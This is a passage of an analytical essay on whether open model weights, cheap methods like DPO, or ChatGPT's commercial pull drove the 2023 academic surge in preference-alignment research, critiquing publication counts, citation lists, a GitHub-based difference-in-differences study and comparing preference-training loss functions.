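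Meta gave LLaMA's weights to researchers who applied for them, under a licence that ruled out commercial use. About a week later someone posted a download link on the message board 4chan. The leak probably changed less for universities than for hobbyists, since Meta had meant the weights for academics, and it didn't change the licence. Groups that fine-tuned LLaMA often published only the difference between their weights and Meta's, which readers had to add to a copy of the original. Llama 2 removed the need for this in July. If access rules had been holding academics back, their output should have risen after July as well as after February, but checking this would take a count of papers by month.

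### Paper counts and what they leave out

Nobody seems to have published a monthly count of papers on RLHF or preference optimisation. Existing counts cover research on language models as a whole, and nearly all are yearly.

The largest comes from *Analyzing 16,193 LLM Papers for Fun and Profits* (Xia, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), which used a small Llama model to pick out papers about large language models from the titles and abstracts of 168,331 papers at 77 computer science conferences. (The lead author is Zhiqiu Xia of Rutgers University, not the Mengzhou Xia who worked on SimPO.) *LLLMs* (Kostikova, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a survey of research on the models' limitations, instead searched for any of 90 keywords in preprints on arXiv, where most AI researchers post papers before publication.

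| Year | Papers at 77 conferences | Change on the year before | Preprints with a keyword | Share of preprints searched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 503 | | | |
| 2020 | 1,105 | +120% | | |
| 2021 | 1,595 | +44% | | |
| 2022 | 2,027 | +27% | 5,726 | 11% |
| 2023 | 3,854 | +90% | 13,361 | 20% |
| 2024 | 7,109 | +84% | 27,700 | 32% |

Xia and colleagues date the sharp increase from 2022, but by their own figures growth was slowest that year. The field's growth was slowing when ChatGPT appeared, and then the growth rate more than tripled.

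A stricter definition makes the jump larger. Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research*, counted papers at five leading conferences whose extracted keywords contained the phrase "language model". They found fewer than 340 a year through 2022, then 944 in 2023 and 3,720 in 2025. Reinforcement learning, the broader field that includes RLHF, grew steadily over the same years. Khanbayov and Kurban make no claim about what caused these trends.

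In the same data, papers on diffusion models, the technique behind most image generators, rose from about 128 in 2022 to 757 in 2023, a steeper rise than for language-model papers. So a subject unrelated to chat assistants could also take off in 2023. The makers of Stable Diffusion, an image generator, had released its weights in August 2022, which fits the supply-side account. But companies were also selling image generators by then, so the two explanations are as hard to separate here as they are for preference alignment.

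None of these counts isolates the academic surge. Papers that send prompts to ChatGPT through OpenAI's interface and papers on robots that take spoken orders count as much as papers that retrain a model. The yearly totals also mix universities with companies, though Xia and colleagues do rank institutions. Google was first or second from 2019 to 2023, and by 2024 Tsinghua, Nanyang Technological University, Zhejiang University and the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology were among the leaders. Xia and colleagues think that open models probably helped universities gain ground, along with more collaboration with industry and a broader institutional focus on AI. Their explanation is a guess, and it draws on both the open-weights and commercial-demand accounts.

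The conference year is also a poor guide to when people did the work. Papers for ICLR 2023, a machine-learning conference, were due in September 2022, before ChatGPT existed. The deadline for ACL 2023, the main conference on language processing, fell in January, before LLaMA. NeurIPS and EMNLP, with deadlines in May and June, were the first large AI conferences whose authors could have used LLaMA. LLaMA therefore can't account for all of the 90 percent rise in 2023, but nearly all the papers in the 2024 row date from after the release of both ChatGPT and LLaMA.

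Preprints appear sooner than published versions, but they cluster around conference deadlines. Zhang, Kostikova and colleagues (2023), a German group that tracks the most-cited AI preprints, examined a spike in language-processing papers in the week of 21 May 2023. Of the 964 papers posted that week, 238 mentioned ACL in their comments, because final versions for that conference were due. QLoRA was posted the same week and DPO the next, shortly after the NeurIPS deadline. DPO was posted 94 days after LLaMA's release and 180 days after ChatGPT's, but the project may have started before either release.

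*Paper Espresso* (Du, Huang and colleagues, 2026) is the closest thing to a monthly series on RLHF itself. It summarises the 2 to 3 percent of preprints that Hugging Face users vote for and extracts keywords from each. RLHF appeared in about a quarter of the reinforcement-learning papers in mid-2024. By early 2025, GRPO had reached about 65 percent and displaced RLHF. Academics and companies mostly use GRPO for tasks with answers a computer can check, such as mathematics problems. These shares cover only papers popular on Hugging Face. The series also starts in May 2023, the month DPO appeared, so it is better evidence for when the surge faded than for when it began.

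### DPO in the citation lists

Citations to the DPO paper give a narrower measure. The German group has published several lists of the forty most-cited AI preprints, with citation counts adjusted for the week each paper appeared so that newer papers are not at a disadvantage. Eger, Leiter and colleagues (2023) collected citations on 29 July 2023, Zhang and colleagues in late October, and Leiter, Belouadi and colleagues (2024) on 20 November 2024.

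| Paper | Posted in the week of | July 2023 | October 2023 | November 2024 | Growth, October to November |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 26 February 2023 | 874 | 2,243 | 9,170 | 4 times |
| Tree of Thoughts | 14 May 2023 | 49 | 237 | 1,140 | 5 times |
| QLoRA | 21 May 2023 | 30 | 186 | 1,648 | 9 times |
| DPO | 28 May 2023 | 9 or fewer | 96 | 2,025 | 21 times |

The July figure for DPO is inferred from the paper's absence from the list, which required ten citations for a paper from that week.

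DPO gained citations slowly in the summer of 2023 and then very quickly over the next year. In October 2023 it had half as many as QLoRA, which was only a week older, but by November 2024 it had more. No other paper from the first half of 2023 that appears on both months' lists had even a tenfold increase in citations. DPO's rank rose from 22 in October 2023 to 14 in January 2024 and 7 in November 2024.

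Tree of Thoughts is a prompting method in which a model explores several lines of reasoning before it answers, so researchers can use it without access to a model's weights. It fell from rank 14 to rank 35, whereas it should have kept pace with DPO if public attention to chat assistants had lifted all related work equally. Leiter and colleagues suggest that it was costly and hard to set up, and that interest in prompting techniques may have declined. This evidence is limited because it compares only two papers, and citations of DPO can come from companies or from work on other topics. But the pattern favours the supply-side account, and it puts the acceleration after October 2023, well after LLaMA's release.

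### Open models without ChatGPT, June 2021 to November 2022

For about seventeen months before ChatGPT's release, academics had LoRA and open models. Some of them used reinforcement learning on language models in 2022. Quark, from May, trained a model to drop habits such as toxic or repetitive writing. An automatic scorer graded the model's text, and the model learned to connect each grade with a label, so that a user could ask for the best grade. ILQL, from the University of California, Berkeley, followed in June. It learned offline, from a fixed record of texts and their rewards, a year before DPO did. In October, the Allen Institute for AI and several partners published RL4LMs, a software library and set of test tasks for this kind of training.

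All three papers used small models such as GPT-2 and T5, and mostly automatic scores instead of human comparisons. They support the claim that some academics were interested in preference alignment before there was a market for it. But they are very few, and they did not lead to a surge of similar work.

A defender of the supply-side account can answer that the open models of the time were too weak for preference training to help much, because it draws out abilities that a base model already has. Meta reported that the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA outperformed the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on most benchmarks. Before LLaMA's release in February 2023, then, a researcher who wanted GPT-3's quality needed a model far too large for academic hardware.

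This answer holds for anyone who wanted to build a good assistant, but much less for anyone who wanted to invent a training method. The DPO paper used GPT-J, released in June 2021, for summarisation, and the comparisons behind its summary and dialogue tests were public by April 2022. Its dialogue model, Pythia, was newer, but GPT-J could have been used instead. A university therefore had nearly everything it needed for the DPO paper, apart from the formula, a year before the paper was written.

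The other supply-side answer is that PPO was too unstable for small groups, and the later record supports it. A mid-2024 Interconnects post described the Allen Institute's PPO models as perhaps the first decent open ones since StableVicuna in April 2023. PPO remained rare outside companies during those fourteen months, despite plentiful open weights and enormous interest in chat assistants. Once the institute's team committed to the job, it got PPO working with a few weeks of graduate students' time, so a strong group could manage it, but few bothered.

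A simpler explanation is that nobody was selling a chat assistant that people wanted before ChatGPT, so few academics had a reason to work on preference alignment. OpenAI described its method in March 2022, but academics did not rush to copy it in the nine months before ChatGPT. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that they were waiting only for the technical means. Something about ChatGPT mattered, though not necessarily the commercial demand for chat assistants.

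ChatGPT may also have prompted the cheap methods themselves. DPO was one of several simpler substitutes for PPO that appeared within seven weeks in the spring of 2023. In April researchers at Alibaba and Tsinghua University posted RRHF, which replaces PPO with a ranking of candidate answers, and in May a Google team posted SLiC-HF, which also avoids PPO. Researchers had known the mathematics behind DPO's main formula long before then. The groups probably all began looking for alternatives to PPO for the same reason, and the obvious one is the struggle to reproduce ChatGPT. If so, the few researchers who invented DPO were responding to demand or attention, even though DPO counts as supply for the many groups that later used it.

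### ChatGPT without a capable open model, 86 days

Between the release of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 and that of LLaMA on 24 February 2023, ChatGPT was widely known, but the available open models were still the older ones.

Academics reacted quickly to ChatGPT. Sixteen of the forty papers on the list by Eger and colleagues went online in January or February, before LLaMA's release. Six of them have ChatGPT in their titles, and several of these test its abilities, such as in mathematics or across languages. Two others propose ways to recognise machine-written text. None of the sixteen trains a language model on comparisons between its answers.

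Academics turned to ChatGPT within weeks, but they did work that needs no weights, such as testing the assistant through its website. This fits the supply-side account. It fits the commercial-demand account less well, because by January companies already needed better preference training and academics were studying something else.

The evidence is weaker than it looks, however. A project that trains models on preferences takes longer than an evaluation of a website, so 86 days may have been too short. Less-cited papers on preference alignment may have appeared in the same weeks. The list is also a poor sample of universities, because Zhang and colleagues found that their top forty leaned strongly towards companies compared with a wider set of about 9,000 papers. GPT-J, OPT and Flan-T5 were also available, so a researcher determined to work on preferences could have started with those, as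 Rafailov and colleagues partly did.

Eger and colleagues found the word "ChatGPT" in about 6 percent of preprints on language processing and machine learning in late March, after which the share fell. In a broader set of preprints that ran to September, Zhang and colleagues found that ChatGPT settled at around 2.5 percent while LLaMA climbed to about 2 percent. Researchers were moving from the closed product to models they could change. The LLaMA paper was also the most cited of the half-year, which Eger and colleagues suggest was partly because researchers could fine-tune the model even with modest hardware.

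### Both together, and still a delay

LLaMA first affected a related technique, training models on example answers. Stanford presented Alpaca, a version of LLaMA trained this way, 17 days after the release, and other groups soon did the same. This speed shows that academics had been waiting for a better model, at least for that purpose. Preference training came much more slowly, with Zephyr appearing eight months after LLaMA and five months after DPO.

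Lambert attributes the second delay to the search for the right data and settings, which lasted until about the autumn. He says Zephyr, Tülu 2 and other models of that season then "opened the floodgates" of research on this stage of training. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, made Zephyr from Mistral 7B. A few weeks later the Allen Institute reused the settings, including the low learning rate that most groups had missed, to make Tülu 2 from Llama 2. According to Interconnects, people had spent months mostly trying to carry over habits from PPO to DPO, which probably needs different scales and datasets.

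The data may have mattered as much as the settings. Zephyr was trained on UltraFeedback, a collection of answers rated by GPT-4 that a group led from Tsinghua University posted in early October 2023. In the Allen Institute's later experiments on the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, DPO raised the average test score by 1.3 points with Anthropic's older dialogue data and by 2.9 points with UltraFeedback. Switching from DPO to PPO on UltraFeedback added another 1.2 points. Interconnects concluded that the choice between popular datasets usually matters more than the choice between variants of the algorithm. If that is right, researchers lacked good free comparison data for part of 2023, even though they had open weights and a method.

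Zephyr drew attention for its results on MT-Bench and AlpacaEval, which both use GPT-4 as the judge. Because Zephyr was also trained on GPT-4's ratings, it had an advantage on these tests that is hard to measure, as Interconnects points out. UltraFeedback also contained some questions from TruthfulQA, a test of factual honesty. Part of Zephyr's apparent improvement may therefore have been inflated scores. This matters little for the timing of the surge, because researchers respond to scores, but it weakens the claim that DPO suddenly began to work in October.

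Lambert is also not neutral, because he had ties to both projects he credits. He had worked at Hugging Face, where he helped with the TRL software that Zephyr used, and he was on the team that made Tülu 2. He was also close enough to see what happened. The citation lists are independent of him and support his account, since DPO took off after October. They can't date the shift more exactly because they have no data between late October and January.

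University researchers made neither of the two models on their own. Tülu 2 was beyond academic scale. Its largest version took a single training run of several weeks, and Interconnects acknowledges free hardware from Google. Universities got the recipe, which they could use on a model of seven billion parameters. By mid-2024 TRL offered seven versions of the DPO loss, and Interconnects described a field that was broadening because so many people were making their first contribution to it. That fits a surge in which low cost let newcomers enter the field.

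The timing fits less well with academics following companies closely, because academics were embracing DPO while its commercial value was still doubtful. According to a November 2023 post on Interconnects, no commercial model behind a paid interface was known to use DPO, and one company had tried the method and decided against it.

### Was there a single trigger?

Among the individual releases, LLaMA has the best claim to having prompted academic interest, and accounts of the period often start with it. It clearly set off the work on example answers. The case is weaker for preference alignment, because neither the DPO paper nor Zephyr used LLaMA, and Tülu 2 used its successor. Other developers were also close behind Meta. The Falcon models from the United Arab Emirates appeared around the end of May 2023, so without LLaMA, researchers would probably have waited only months for a capable open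 model.

Mistral 7B, released about a month before Zephyr, probably mattered less than the dates alone suggest. According to Interconnects, it deserves some of the credit and was almost certainly a better base than Llama 2 at small sizes, but Zephyr's settings also worked on Llama 2 within weeks. Without Mistral AI, the first convincing DPO model would probably have been somewhat worse and perhaps a month or two later.

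DPO is harder to replace. Open PPO models almost vanished for a year, which suggests that weights alone would have produced far less preference research from universities. But RRHF and SLiC-HF were available as alternatives, and DPO had little effect until somebody found a dataset and a learning rate that suited it. The supply-side account fits the dates only if several things had to be in place at once, namely a decent open model, a method without PPO, free comparisons and settings that others could copy. The last of these arrived in October 2023, and DPO's citations grew afterwards.

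The dates don't show whether academics would have taken up preference alignment without a market for chat assistants, because no period before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 combined a capable open model with a simple, stable method. They do make it unlikely that the market was enough by itself. Companies needed the technique throughout 2023, but academics took it up only once they had a method that a university could run.

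## Did releasing open weights increase academic research?

Measuring how much open weights increased academic research requires a comparison group of people who lived through the same months but for whom the weights made little difference. The order of events alone can't show how much research would have happened anyway. *Position* (2025), which argues that AI companies should be made to release small versions of their best models, treats LLaMA's release as a natural experiment. It lists about 15,800 citations, more than 7.7 million downloads of the most popular variant, and over 60 peer-reviewed studies that used LLaMA derivatives for safety research. Researchers clearly used the model a lot, but these figures don't include a comparison group. Without LLaMA, many of those researchers might have done much the same work on OPT or Falcon, or spent the time on other research.

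In *Open Sourcing GPTs* (2025), Mahyar Habibi, an economist at Bocconi University, estimated that people who worked on large language models (LLMs) more than doubled their coding activity after LLaMA came out, compared with programmers outside AI. A relative increase is believable, but the estimate is probably far too large, and LLaMA may have caused only part of the increase.

### Language-model researchers and web developers

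Papers appear months after the work, so Habibi counted activity on GitHub, the site where most programmers store and share code. GitHub records a "contribution" when someone changes code, reviews another person's code, reports a problem or proposes a change. The counts are weekly, so Habibi could look at the weeks just before and after 24 February 2023.

Habibi started with about 108,000 papers that had their own code on GitHub, trained a classifier to pick out those related to LLMs, and counted everyone who had contributed to the code of those papers as an LLM researcher. Habibi then excluded Meta's employees and anyone with no contributions in the weeks before the release, which left about 6,400 people. The comparison group consists of about 4,800 contributors to twenty popular projects that are not mainly about AI, such as the web framework Django, the game engine Godot and the programming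 language Go. Habibi did not use other AI researchers for comparison because language models were changing their work too.

A language model then classified people as academic or industry based on their GitHub profiles. Judging by the sample sizes, roughly 3,500 of the 6,400 were academics, 1,600 worked in industry and 1,300 had profiles too unclear to classify.

Habibi measured each person against their own past. If c is the number of contributions that person i made in week t, and c̄ is the same person's weekly average before the release, the outcome is

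$$y_{it} = \frac{c_{it} - \bar{c}_i}{\bar{c}_i}$$

A value of 1 means that the person was twice as active as before. The method is difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change in the comparison group from the change among LLM researchers:

$$y_{it} = \alpha_i + \tau_t + \beta\,(\text{LLM}_i \times \text{after}_t) + \varepsilon_{it}$$

The term α accounts for lasting differences between people, and τ accounts for whatever affected everyone in a given week, such as a public holiday. The coefficient β is the extra change among LLM researchers after the release. It measures LLaMA's effect only if the two groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount.

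The estimates below are percentages of a person's earlier activity, with standard errors in brackets. An estimate within about two standard errors of zero could easily be due to chance.

| Measure | All LLM researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| All contributions, 21 weeks | 120 (20) | 135 (22) | 89 (40) |
| The same, allowing each group its own trend | 134 (24) | 145 (27) | 113 (65) |
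| Commits (code changes) to public projects only | 37 (13) | 43 (15) | 27 (20) |
| Daily contributions, stopping before GPT-4 | 34 (10) | 31 (12) | 40 (17) |
| The same, allowing each group its own trend | 62 (8) | 59 (11) | 75 (17) |

Habibi summarises the range as 40 to 140 percent but claims only a "potentially causal interpretation". There was a lot of LLM research in the spring of 2023, and nobody recorded which researchers used LLaMA.

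### Who counts as an LLM researcher

The largest problem is how Habibi chose the LLM researchers. Habibi downloaded the list of papers in January 2024 and kept everything posted since 2019, apparently without a cut-off at LLaMA's release. More than a quarter of the papers (28,755) date from 2023. The share is probably higher for LLM papers alone, since in Xia and colleagues' conference counts, 42 percent of the LLM papers from 2019 to 2023 date from 2023. Many of the 6,400 may therefore count as LLM researchers only because of a paper they posted after LLaMA came out.

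Habibi's method identifies LLM researchers by their papers, and writing an LLM paper produces GitHub activity. Suppose two doctoral students each made one contribution a week in February 2023. One starts a language-model project in April, makes five contributions a week and posts the paper in June. The other continues with a different subject. Habibi's method counts the first student as an LLM researcher and includes her 400 percent rise in the average, but leaves out the second student. Even if LLaMA had no effect on anyone, a group chosen this way would show growth in the spring of 2023, because its members all went on to do LLM work.

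The comparison group has much less of this bias because it consists of contributors to large, long-running projects, whether or not they started something new that year.

Habibi tried two other ways of identifying LLM researchers. Taking everyone whose paper had the words "language model" in its title or abstract gave an estimate of 140 percent, and using a cluster of papers on language processing gave 124 percent. Both draw on the same list of papers, so they have the same weakness. A better check would keep only people who had posted an LLM paper before 24 February 2023. The estimate would probably fall, but the published results don't show by how much.

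Dropping people with no earlier contributions removes some of the most extreme cases. But it also removes anyone who started contributing on GitHub because of LLaMA, and the supply-side account is largely about these newcomers.

### Averages of percentages

The outcome is also sensitive to people who did very little beforehand. If one person goes from 1 contribution a week to 5 and another goes from 20 to 22, their increases of 400 and 10 percent average to 205 percent, but their combined contributions rise by only 29 percent, from 21 to 27. A person's activity can't fall by more than 100 percent but can rise without limit, so a few nearly inactive people who became busy can raise the average a lot.

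Habibi reran the analysis on plain counts, saying that these give more weight to very active users. LLM researchers made about 0.8 more contributions a week than expected from the comparison group, and the increase was almost the same for academics and industry. Habibi also ran a Poisson regression, which estimates proportional changes in count data. The estimates were 1.13 overall, 1.17 for academics and 1.10 for industry.

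Habibi doesn't explain whether these estimates are ratios or logarithms. If they are ratios, activity rose by 13, 17 and 10 percent, but if they are logarithms, it roughly tripled. Ratios fit much better with the increase of 0.8 contributions a week. If that was a rise of 13 percent, LLM researchers had been making about six contributions a week, which is plausible for people who write code for their papers. If activity tripled, they had been making about one every three weeks. The standard errors also support the ratio reading, since the logarithm reading would put the Poisson result more than forty standard errors from zero, while the result from the simple count was about three standard errors from zero.

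On this reading, the total amount of coding by LLM researchers grew by about an eighth. The counts, which Habibi takes as confirmation of the main result, do show that activity went up, but they give little support to the 120 percent figure.

### ChatGPT in the background

Habibi points out that if LLaMA also made the programmers in the comparison group a little more active, the estimates are too low. They could also be too high, because anything else that made LLM researchers more active, but not Django's contributors, counts as an effect of LLaMA. There were many such influences in early 2023. ChatGPT had been out for three months, and on 1 March, five days after LLaMA's release, OpenAI began selling programmers access to the model behind ChatGPT, so anyone who paid could build experiments on it.

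At least twelve of the 21 weeks come after the release week, so the period begins no earlier than the last days of 2022 and the whole baseline falls after ChatGPT's launch. A group that started a project in January because of ChatGPT, read for a few weeks and began coding in March would look the same as a group responding to LLaMA.

The two groups were not moving in parallel before the release either. Habibi found a "moderate pre-trend" among LLM researchers and dealt with it in two ways. Allowing each group its own linear trend raised the estimate to 134 percent. Synthetic difference-in-differences, which gives the most weight to members of the comparison group whose earlier activity best matches that of the LLM researchers, produced an estimate close to the main result. These checks make it unlikely that a steady drift explains the whole increase, but they can't rule out an accelerating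 boom, because it wouldn't follow a straight line and Django's contributors weren't part of it.

GPT-4, which OpenAI released on 14 March, is an obvious alternative explanation. Habibi ended the period on 13 March and still found a rise of 34 percent. But that estimate also leaves out the week of LLaMA's release, so it covers only the eleven days from 3 to 13 March, and LLaMA's weights did not leak until 3 March. A few groups were quick, but it is hard to see how thousands of people could have been working with LLaMA by then.

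Habibi interprets the smaller figure as the start of a growing effect, but it fits a general boom equally well. So does a dip in activity during the release week. Habibi attributes the dip to researchers trying out the new model, but most of them could not have had it yet.

One result does count in Habibi's favour: the daily figures show no jump after GPT-4, the most talked-about AI release of that spring. If public excitement alone were enough to increase LLM researchers' output, one would expect a jump then.

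Conference deadlines could also have contributed to the rise, since the weeks after LLaMA's release led up to the NeurIPS deadline on 17 May. Habibi answers that activity was as high in the week after the deadline as in the week before. Running the same comparison for spring 2022 would show how much of the rise happens every year.

### Academics against industry

If the supply-side account is right, open weights should have affected academics more than companies, since big companies already had their own models. Habibi's figures of 135 percent for academics and 89 percent for industry initially appear to fit this. In public commits, Habibi found a clear rise among academics but no rise in industry distinguishable from zero.

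However, the difference between the groups could easily be due to chance. The gap of 46 points has a standard error of about 46 if the two estimates are independent. They aren't fully independent because both use the same comparison group, but even the most generous correction for this leaves the gap at 1.4 standard errors. For public commits, the gap is at most 1.1 standard errors. Industry's estimate of 27 percent has a 95 percent interval from about −12 to 66, which includes the 43 percent for academics. The industry sample is less than half the size of the academic one, so a real effect there would be harder to detect.

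The order reverses in the short period before GPT-4, with 40 percent for industry and 31 percent for academics, but that gap could also be due to chance. Sorting people by employer adds some noise too, because the profiles listed their employers at the time Habibi collected them. A student who took a company job late in 2023 would count as industry for the whole period.

Even if Habibi's estimate were perfect, it would not isolate research on preference alignment. The classifier was trained on papers that language models had labeled by whether they were "in any way related" to LLMs, so a paper that tested ChatGPT on exam questions and one that trained a reward model would both count. The study period also ends around late May 2023, just as DPO appeared. At most, Habibi's results support the general idea that a capable open model leads to more research. Cleaner tests of that idea come from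 sciences where the cost of access fell without an event like ChatGPT's release at the same time.

### Mice, a games camera and satellite images

In the 1990s the chemical company DuPont controlled patents on two ways of engineering mice. Onco mice are prone to cancer. Cre-lox mice let scientists switch off a chosen gene in a chosen tissue. Academics needed costly licences to use them and had to report their progress to DuPont every year. In 1998 and 1999 the US National Institutes of Health signed agreements with DuPont under which, according to the American Economic Association, researchers only had to fill in a one-page form and pay a small fee.

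The agreements covered hundreds of kinds of engineered mice, while others remained available on the same terms as before, which gave economists a natural comparison group. In *Of mice and academics*, Murray, Aghion and colleagues (2009) measured follow-on research by citations to the papers that first described each mouse. Citations rose for the mice that became easier to get, and most of the increase came from researchers who had not cited that mouse before. In the published version, *Of Mice and Academics*, Aghion, Dewatripont and colleagues (2016) found that openness brought in new researchers and a wider range of research topics. They also found no decline in the creation of new mice, despite a common worry that scientists would stop making them if they earned less from them.

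This is much better evidence than Habibi's. It compares groups of mice rather than people, and the economists did not choose the mice based on later research. Nor did interest in mouse genetics suddenly surge that same year for only the two DuPont technologies. The economists also expected openness to help most in basic research where starting a new line of work is expensive, as it was in preference alignment with PPO.

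Microsoft's Kinect, a motion-sensing camera for a games console, is a closer parallel to LLaMA because a company built it for its own market and academics put it to other uses. Soon after its launch in 2010, outsiders worked out how to connect it to an ordinary computer, which cut the price of motion sensing to about that of a toy. In *Understanding Team Knowledge Production*, Teodoridis used this hack to study who joins research teams, and found that cheap equipment partly replaced specialists in motion sensing, while specialists from other areas took part more.

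DPO may have had a similar effect. Running PPO required someone who understood reinforcement learning, whereas DPO needs only the skills of ordinary language-model training. If DPO did have this effect, many of the new authors on preference alignment should have come from other parts of language research. Mengzhou Xia, who had worked on pruning, is one example.

Landsat has the largest numbers but the weakest evidence that free access increased research. The US Geological Survey made images from these Earth-observing satellites free in 2008. *Current and near-term advances in Earth observation for ecological applications*, a review of satellite data for ecologists, describes an exponential increase in use since then and counts 27,392 papers by July 2020. That total includes papers written before 2008, and computers and software for handling images improved over the same years. Like the download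 figures for LLaMA, the count shows that scientists found the data useful, but it doesn't separate new users from scientists who had already been buying the images.

The mouse agreements and the Kinect hack both changed who did the research, which is the part of the supply-side account that Habibi's data can hardly test. But in both cases the interest existed before costs fell, which helps the demand-side account. Academics wanted the mice badly enough that the government negotiated on their behalf, and computer scientists had been working on motion sensing for years. Lower costs brought in people who already had a use for the tools, whereas the source of academics' interest in preference alignment is in dispute.

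### What researchers did with the weights

Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles (2025), researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), looked at what published papers did with open models and asked whether a closed model would have served as well. They published the results in October 2025 in *The Use of Open Models in Research*.

The study covered eight families of open models released between 2019 and April 2024, including GPT-2, Llama 2, Mistral and Llama 3. For each family, it reviewed up to 100 of the most cited papers that mentioned the models in the title or abstract. Of 516 different papers, 242 used a model in a way that required its weights. Some of these used several of the models and are counted more than once, which brings the total to 258. The percentages are based on that total.

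| What the researchers did with the weights | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuned the model for a task or domain | 67% |
| Examined its internal workings | 27% |
| Compressed it | 27% |
| Modified it in some other way | 16% |
| Continued its pretraining | 8% |
| Combined it with another model | 8% |
| Tested it on different hardware | 1% |

Miller and colleagues read about 200 papers that mentioned GPT-4 or Claude 3. Unlike the papers on open models, those that used these closed models did almost nothing but send them prompts. The team found eight papers that fine-tuned a closed model, but only by searching specifically for them.

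Preference training is a form of fine-tuning, and Miller and colleagues describe DPO as common in their sample, though they give no separate count. Their list of methods includes PPO and more than a dozen methods related to DPO, and they use SimPO as an example of work that nobody could have done through a company's interface. OpenAI's fine-tuning service did not offer DPO when these papers were written. It does now, but customers can only choose the method, upload up to 512 megabytes of data and adjust three settings. They can apply DPO but can't change its formula, which many university papers did.

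This is good evidence that academics could not have done much of this work without open weights. It doesn't show how much open weights increased research, because Miller and colleagues only sampled papers that mention an open model and so have no estimate of how much research there would have been without such models. They also left the original LLaMA out of their eight model families, so their data can't be used to check Habibi's results on that release.

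GPT-2 is the hardest case for the view that academics took up preference alignment because open weights and cheap methods became available. Of the hundred GPT-2 papers reviewed, 49 needed the weights, compared with 50 for Llama 3. Academics were used to analyzing GPT-2's internals and retraining it, yet very few used it for preference training before ChatGPT.

The figures on authors' employers need similar care. Academics contributed to 87 percent of the papers, which Miller and colleagues think is mainly because universities publish more than companies do. Sorting by citations may also skew the sample toward well-known laboratories, since their papers are cited more. Companies contributed to half of the papers, and about 35 percent had both academic and company authors. Roughly half therefore had academic authors but none from a company, and about one in seven had company authors but no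 academics. Open weights clearly allowed universities to work on language models by themselves, but companies still contributed to a large share of the most cited work.

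## Who wrote the early preference-training papers, and with which models?

The evidence so far covers language-model research in general, and preference alignment is a small part of it. The papers that introduced preference-alignment methods contain more direct clues, such as who employed the authors, which models they trained, what machines they used and what reasons they gave. To avoid picking examples that favour one account, this section uses the eight methods that Meng and colleagues compared with SimPO in May 2024, plus SimPO itself. In order of appearance, these are RRHF, SLiC-HF, DPO, IPO, CPO, KTO, ORPO, R-DPO and SimPO.

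Meng and colleagues compared only offline methods, which suit academic hardware, so we can't tell from this sample whether academics preferred such methods to PPO. The rule excludes at least two 2023 papers they cite about PPO itself, one on how to make it work and one on reducing its memory use. It also favours successful methods, since researchers rarely test a new method against one that nobody uses.

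### What each method changed

One notation fits nearly all nine methods. Let g be the log-probability of the preferred answer minus that of the rejected answer under the model being trained, and let g_ref be the same gap under the frozen reference model. DPO trains the model to raise g above g_ref. RRHF and SimPO use ḡ, the gap between the two answers' average log-probabilities per word fragment, because summing log-probabilities puts long answers at a disadvantage. The Greek letters other than π and σ are settings that the lab chooses.

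The last column of the table gives each method's average win rate on AlpacaEval 2 across the four starting models that Meng and colleagues used. In this test, GPT-4 Turbo judges a model's answers to 805 questions against GPT-4 Turbo's own, and the win rate is corrected for answer length. Before preference training, the four models averaged 14 percent.

| Method | Date | Loss for one pair of answers | Frozen reference model? | Average win rate |
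|---|---|---|---|---|
| RRHF | April 2023 | max(0, −ḡ) − λ log π(y_w) | No | 20% |
| SLiC-HF | May 2023 | max(0, δ − g) − λ log π(y_w) | No | 19% |
| DPO | May 2023 | −log σ(β(g − g_ref)) | Yes | 25% |
| IPO | October 2023 | (g − g_ref − 1/(2τ))² | Yes | 21% |
| CPO | January 2024 | −log σ(βg) − λ log π(y_w) | No | 18% |
| KTO | February 2024 | Scores each answer separately against the reference | Yes | 21% |
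| ORPO | March 2024 | −log p(y_w) − λ log σ(gap in log-odds), where p is an average probability per fragment | No | 20% |
| R-DPO | March 2024 | −log σ(β(g − g_ref) + α × extra length of the preferred answer) | Yes | 26% |
| SimPO | May 2024 | −log σ(βḡ − γ) | No | 30% |

Only raising the probability of one answer and lowering that of the other doesn't work. When Rafailov and colleagues tried it on Reddit summaries, some of the model's output consisted almost entirely of the word "when". The model has to be kept near its starting point, which DPO does with a reference model. RRHF, SLiC-HF, CPO and ORPO instead add a term that rewards the model for giving a good answer a high probability. Zhao, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *SLiC-HF*, point out that this needs no extra copy of the weights.

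*RRHF* (Yuan, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) also ranks more than two answers at once. It used up to six per prompt, some from the dataset and some that the model wrote before training began. This takes more GPU memory per prompt than PPO, but training needs only one or two models, while PPO needs four.

IPO keeps the reference model and doesn't lower training costs. As *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) explains, its loss is a regression, so the model should widen the gap between preferred and rejected answers only by a fixed amount. Meng and colleagues describe IPO's purpose as theoretical, since it avoids DPO's assumption that a score for each answer can replace comparisons between answers. R-DPO doesn't lower training costs either, but reduces the influence of pairs in which the preferred answer is longer, so that the model doesn't learn to favor length.

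According to *KTO* (2024), its method learns from answers marked good or bad, so nobody has to collect two answers to the same prompt and compare them. Its loss function draws on prospect theory, an account of how people weigh gains and losses. ORPO removes a stage of training because it can start from a base model and learn from example answers and comparisons in one run. But Meng and colleagues got better results with ORPO by starting from a model already trained on example answers, which brings the extra stage back.

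CPO is roughly DPO without the reference model, plus the term for the preferred answer, and had done well in machine translation. SimPO needs neither the reference model nor the extra term, and relies mostly on the averaging per word fragment instead. On one of the four starting models, SimPO scored 21.5 percent, against 15.1 for DPO. Without the averaging, it scored 11.9, and the model wrote long, repetitive answers. Setting the margin γ to zero lowered the score less, to 16.8.

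Three of the six methods that came after DPO (CPO, ORPO and SimPO) reduced the computing needed for training by dropping the reference model, and a fourth, KTO, made the data cheaper. These savings were small next to the earlier ones. Meng and colleagues measured about 20 percent less running time and 10 percent less memory for SimPO than for a standard version of DPO, though they add that DPO could match the memory figure if the lab ran the reference model separately. LoRA had cut the estimated memory needs of PPO by five-sixths. A lab that could run SimPO could almost certainly run DPO, so these savings explain little of why researchers kept inventing variants.

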